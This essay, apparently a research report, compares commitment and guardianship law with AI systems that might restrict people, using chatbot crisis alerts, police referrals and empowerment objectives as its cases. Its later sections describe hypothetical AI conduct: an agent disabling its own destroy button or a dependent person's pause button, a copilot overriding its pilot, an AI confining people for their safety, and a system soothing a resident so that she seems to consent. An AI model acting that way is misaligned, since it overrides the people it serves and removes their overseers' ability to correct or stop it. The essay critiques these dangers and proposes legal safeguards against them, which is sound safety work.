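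- If she denies that she was ever ill and believes the money will come back tenfold, she probably cannot weigh the decision. The April directive is then the best available guide to what she wants.
- If she has lost capacity but says that a nurse injured her during a hospital stay in August, she is raising something she could not have known in April. Her psychiatrist should look for another hospital or for treatment at home, since she never agreed to go back to a place where she had been hurt.

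This approach follows the model in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, under which a directive takes effect only once the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. The person describes in advance what her loss of capacity looks like, which helps a psychiatrist who has never met her and sees only a cheerful, articulate woman. But the description has to cover more than disagreement with the directive, because if it listed "wanting to cancel this directive" as a symptom, any change of mind would count as proof that she was ill.

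Requiring a loss of capacity can delay treatment. The woman with bipolar disorder wanted help early, but at the start of an episode she may still pass a capacity test, so the psychiatrist might have to wait while she gives away more money. Other versions of the Ulysses contract avoid this delay by applying even if the person is still competent. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects to using them for that condition because the patient is probably competent when others overrule her. The same objection applies to the woman with bipolar disorder on the first night, when she is only a little too cheerful. Her consent in April makes this different from ordinary hard paternalism, but a competent person can usually withdraw consent to medical treatment at any time, even halfway through. Losing the right to leave a hospital seems worse than losing some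 money, which favors keeping that rule in her case.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* analyzed written answers from 565 British people who reported a bipolar diagnosis, and 82% of them endorsed self-binding directives. The share among all people with bipolar disorder may be lower, because the respondents had chosen to take part in a survey about advance planning. Most of those in favor said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Those opposed had practical worries or did not accept that their thinking when unwell was invalid.

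It is also easier to endorse a self-binding directive in a survey than to sign one. The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008, but very few people have completed one, and hospitals rarely use them to provide compulsory care, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

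## What the legal record suggests for AI systems that could restrict people

Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to choose another adult whom OpenAI, the company behind it, may notify if they later seem to be at serious risk of harming themselves. Like a self-binding directive, this is a plan for a future crisis, but it does not commit the user to treatment. However, the person notified may call the police, who may start an emergency hold, so a chatbot can set off the same process as a worried relative or neighbor.

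### Crisis alerts and calls to the police

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the alerts work:

1. The user names an adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. Software looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
3. When it finds one, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
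4. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message contains nothing the user wrote.

The user can remove the contact at any time. The feature is close to what people asked for in focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who works with people who have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide: an option they could set up while they were thinking clearly. But like a psychiatric advance directive, it does nothing for people who never set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT did not mention Trusted Contact to a new user. When she asked about it in voice mode, where it doesn't yet work, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking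 of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, said that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

Parents can get similar alerts about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputes the findings. The detection rate can't be calculated from two alerts in 450 prompts, because many prompts can belong to one conversation that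 needs a single alert. Still, a parent who relied on the feature would probably have expected an alert about at least one of those accounts.

OpenAI treats danger to other people differently from danger to the user, much as the law distinguishes police power from parens patriae. Under its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company does not need the user's agreement to notify law enforcement, and does so when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Trained staff review flagged conversations first. The user need not have mentioned a target, a method or a time.

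OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many led to arrests or were false alarms. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the people it reports are dangerous. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not listed the statistics it will include.

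Some referrals have led to detention or criminal charges. Rijo describes a case in Brazil, relying on a Kyrgyz website's summary of a BBC story. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was detained for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. In Florida, a woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her to the police over violent ideas she had described to its chatbot, Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

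Companies can also restrict users directly. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users to crisis services, but lets operators decide whether to call relatives or the police.

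An alert or a referral is only a report, and other people decide what to do about it. This gives some protection, but such reports often lead to detention, as they did in Allegheny County. If chatbots report more people whose cases are doubtful, some of those people will be put in the kind of hold that seemed to do more harm than good there.

### Why an AI told to preserve options might confine people

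Some researchers want to give AI systems an empowerment objective, a goal defined by how many outcomes a human can bring about. The idea is appealing because such a system would try to keep people able to pursue whatever they turned out to want, without having to guess what that was.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of 32 outcomes has 5 bits, because 2 to the power of 5 is 32, and someone who can choose among 256 has 8. Unreliable options count for less, so a person who can only choose between two coin tosses has 0 bits.

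A dead person cannot bring anything about, so an AI with this objective has a strong reason to keep people alive, which can become a reason to lock them up. The following example is simplified and is not Heitzig and Potham's calculation. Suppose death is worth 0 bits, a year of free life 8 and a year of confined life 5, and the AI gives each year 1% less weight than the year before. If the person survives each year with probability p, the total is the yearly bits divided by (1 − 0.99 × p).

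| Option | Bits per year | Yearly survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom, by the AI's estimate | 8 | 98% | 268 |
| Confinement | 5 | 99.9% | 455 |
| Freedom, if the person is really safer | 8 | 99.5% | 535 |

The AI estimates her yearly risk of death in freedom at 2%, so it concludes that it should confine her. In this example, confinement is the better choice only if that risk is above about 0.8%, so if her true risk is 0.5%, confining her is a mistake. A model trained on data with too many deaths could easily overestimate the risk this much. The mistake would not be discovered, because a woman who stays alive in confinement looks the same whether or not confinement saved her.

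The result also depends on measuring power in bits. Confinement removes seven-eighths of her possible outcomes (224 of 256) but only three of her eight bits. If the AI counted outcomes instead, freedom would score almost three times as high as confinement, even at the pessimistic estimate of 98% survival.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that penalizes low power steeply rather than simply adding up bits. This is meant to stop an AI from sacrificing the weakest people or letting anyone's power collapse later. For one person, with the formula's three aversion settings all at 1, a year with b bits of power carries a penalty of 1 divided by 2 to the power of b. In the example, the penalty is 1/256 for a free year, 1/32 for a confined year and 1 for a year of being dead. The AI tries to keep the expected total penalty low.

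With the same survival rates and discounting, confinement gives a total penalty of about 12, while freedom gives about 33 even when the AI correctly estimates her survival at 99.5%. This AI would therefore confine her without any prediction error. It would do so whenever freedom carried a yearly risk of death above about 0.13%, barely more than the 0.1% in confinement. These figures assume that a dead person still counts as someone with 0 bits, and they are sensitive to the settings. Lowering the setting for unevenness over time from 1 to 0.1 makes the result narrowly favor freedom. Choosing that number is a moral judgment about how much safety is worth, much like choosing k in a rule for detaining dangerous people.

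A third option could avoid the problem. If locking up her medicines would raise her survival to 99.5% and leave her with 7.9 bits, the simple sum would be 528, well above the total for confinement. But an AI can only choose a less restrictive alternative that it has thought of and can provide.

A 2020 experiment shows on a small scale how an AI that preserves someone's options can get in their way. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained a software copilot to share control of a simulated lunar lander with a pilot. They rewarded it partly for empowerment, which they approximated by how much the craft's final position would vary under random control inputs. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because hovering left the craft more places to go than landing did, even though the pilot wanted to land. The copilot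 was useful when they gave empowerment less weight.

### What Heitzig and Potham expect

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that their agent would be cautious about self-harm. It would weigh the power a dangerous object gives someone now against the power they would lose by hurting themselves, and would provide the object only if it believed they would most probably not hurt themselves. Taken literally, "most probably not" is a lenient standard, because even a patient at high risk of suicide is very unlikely to die by suicide in a given year. The steep penalties in the formula could make the agent much stricter than that.

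A proof about shutdown uses a simple model in which a person can do more with an AI agent's help than without it. The agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it, and it assumes that the person will press each with some fixed probability. For most settings of the model, the agent disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press either button too often or to lose too much power without its help.

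The last exception is worrying for anyone who depends heavily on care. A healthy adult who uses the agent to book trains could pause it, but a man who needs it to get out of bed would lose much more power during a pause, so the agent would have more reason to disable his pause button. He would also suffer the most if the agent treated him badly.

The agent would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, especially an irreversible one. In one worked example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the agent waits until it has received the order twice. It would make binding promises about its behavior, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

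### An AI system as conservator

Suppose an AI system runs the home of an 80-year-old man with mild dementia. It controls the front door, pays his bills, orders his medication and answers his phone. It has most of a conservator's powers, although no judge appointed it. If it stops unlocking the door at night because he once got lost, it has made the same decision as a care home that locks its doors, and he may not know that anyone decided this.

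Like a guardian, the system would also produce most of the evidence about him. Several times a day, it could send his daughter and his doctor summaries that describe his complaints as symptoms of dementia. To call a lawyer, he would have to use a phone the system controls, much as Britney Spears needed a court's permission to hire her own lawyer.

An agent with a pure empowerment objective would give the man's wishes little weight. Heitzig and Potham keep their agent from forming beliefs about what a person currently wants, because wants change and are hard to identify. This avoids wrong guesses, which even relatives often make when they try to predict a patient's wishes. But it also means that the man's desire to go out tonight has no more weight than his possible desire to stay in. BW's loud objections persuaded Judge Hilder that she still needed safeguards, but this agent would have no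 reason to treat her differently from a resident who was happy to stay. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns them. It could then take account of past and present wishes, as English decision-makers must.

The agent in the shutdown result, which accepts a pause but disables the destroy button, resembles a guardian who tolerates an inspection but uses the ward's money to fight removal. Each may sincerely believe that the ward would be worse off alone. A court can remove a guardian who disagrees, so people should be able to remove an AI even if it predicts that removal would do harm. One could also use commitment procedure to decide when to restrict an AI system itself, although the reason would then usually be to protect other people.

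### Legal safeguards as rules for AI

Most safeguards in commitment and guardianship law respond to a particular way protection has gone wrong. The table pairs each safeguard with a rule that developers or legislators could adopt for an AI system with power over people.

| Legal safeguard | Failure it answers | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of incapacity or serious danger | Confining people who would merely be better off | The system may restrict someone only to prevent a listed, serious harm, and never just because a choice is unwise |
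| A standard of proof | Confident predictions with little behind them | The estimated risk must be well calibrated on outside data, and the system must be confident that it exceeds a published limit |
| Outside review | Harm that the carer causes or overlooks | A person who does not work for the operator examines evidence that the system did not write |
| A time limit | Restrictions that continue because nobody acts | The restriction ends on a set date unless someone justifies it again with new evidence |
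| Separation of carer and judge | Guardians and hospitals that decide whether they are still needed | The system that cares for the person may propose a restriction but not approve or renew it |
| A route to contest | People who cannot reach a lawyer or do not know they can object | The person can reach a human advocate through a channel the system does not control |

A threshold matters because an AI that only compares totals would confine a person over a one-point difference, such as 455 for confinement and 454 for freedom. Under a legal threshold, some reasons are not enough to confine someone, whatever the totals. A threshold also makes the decision easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a man recently tried to hurt himself but can't easily check an estimate of his future options.

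Fredrick Vars's proposal for commitment courts would work well as a standard of proof for AI. In the first illustration, confinement is the better choice only if the woman's yearly risk of death in freedom is above 0.8%. A rule could require the AI to be 90% confident that the risk is above that level before confining her. If its best estimate was 2% but its data left a one in five chance that the true figure was below 0.8%, it would have to leave her alone. The rule would prevent some of the errors in the table, but it would leave some people in real danger unprotected.

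Existing chatbot alerts satisfy only some of these rules. Trained people check each alert before it goes out, which is more review than some guardianship petitions received in 1987. But the reviewers work for OpenAI or on its behalf, and the company also decides appeals against its own bans. Internal review may be enough for a message to a friend whom the user chose, but it is much less satisfactory for a referral that could put someone in jail, even though police and courts then make their own decisions.

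In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A remark about violence can look different if the chatbot had proposed a story or kept returning to the subject. Whoever reports a person on the basis of a conversation should therefore hand over both sides of it, and the accused should get a copy so they can contest the report.

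A time limit on confinement has to come from outside the system that imposes it. The law ends an involuntary commitment order after a few months even if the hospital is sure that the patient should stay. Heitzig and Potham's agent favors binding promises, but these would not supply such a limit, because in their proof the agent commits itself to the policy it would already have chosen. If that policy is to keep someone confined for 20 years, the promise makes her future more predictable without making her any freer.

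Adding a second AI is also not enough to separate the carer from the judge. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same data, will often make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. A second human doctor might have trained differently and seen different patients.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In some respects an AI could be a better guardian than the people in these cases. Software doesn't need fees, and it would not sell a couple's furniture or bill them for delivering holiday gifts. It also doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. Researchers could give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the person's race or age, to see whether its decision changed, which they can't do with a judge. It might also predict harm more accurately than a clinician, but most of its alarms would still be false because suicide and serious violence are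 rare.

The greatest benefit of AI systems might be making confinement unnecessary. Many people enter nursing homes because nobody can be with them all day. A system that turned off the gas, noticed a fall and reminded someone to eat could let them stay at home, as many of the Vera Institute's clients in New York wanted to. But it would have to monitor them constantly, and "continuous supervision and control" was one of the two parts of Lady Hale's test for a deprivation of liberty.

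Some bad incentives remain even without fees. A company has a reason to over-report, because it will be in the news if it misses a murderer, while a user it reports needlessly may never find out why the police came. The same imbalance leads doctors to hold patients they are unsure about. An operator that charged by the month would also lose money whenever a person no longer needed its system.

Mistakes do more damage when one system makes decisions at scale. The doctors in Pittsburgh often disagreed about whom to hold, which was unfair to patients but limited the damage any one doctor could do and let researchers measure the effect of holds. If every emergency department had followed the same model, similar patients would all have received the same decision, and researchers would have had no one to compare them with. A developer could preserve some of that evidence by randomly assigning people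 in cases near the threshold to either a restriction or a lighter form of help. Many ethics boards would object to randomly restricting people, but it would be easier to defend randomly sparing some people a restriction the system would otherwise have imposed.

An AI could also influence whether someone appears to object. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, a resident's apparent acceptance of her placement can count as consent, but it carries less weight if staff are sedating her. A system that talks to her for hours every day, has learned what cheers her up and changes the subject when she mentions going home might calm her as effectively as a drug. It could do this without intending to, if its developer rewarded it for keeping residents happy. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related danger in their own agent, which might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped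 those people achieve more. Assessors should therefore meet the resident after she has spent some time away from the system, and should be able to read what it has said to her.

Scale threatens human review more directly than any other safeguard. NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT every week, or about 6,000 an hour. Even if software passed one in a hundred of them to a human, reviewers would get 60 new cases an hour, day and night. English councils fell far behind with many fewer people to assess. An AI that could restrict people could create a similar backlog in an afternoon, and reviewers under that pressure would probably approve nearly everything, as judges did with guardianship petitions.

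An AI system's restriction on a person could lapse if no human reviews it within a fixed time. The operator would then have to hire enough reviewers or restrict fewer people. Some people would come to harm when a restriction lapsed because reviewers were busy, so the rule might allow a first restriction of a few hours in the most urgent cases. American states accept a similar risk by letting an emergency hold expire if no one has asked a court to extend it.
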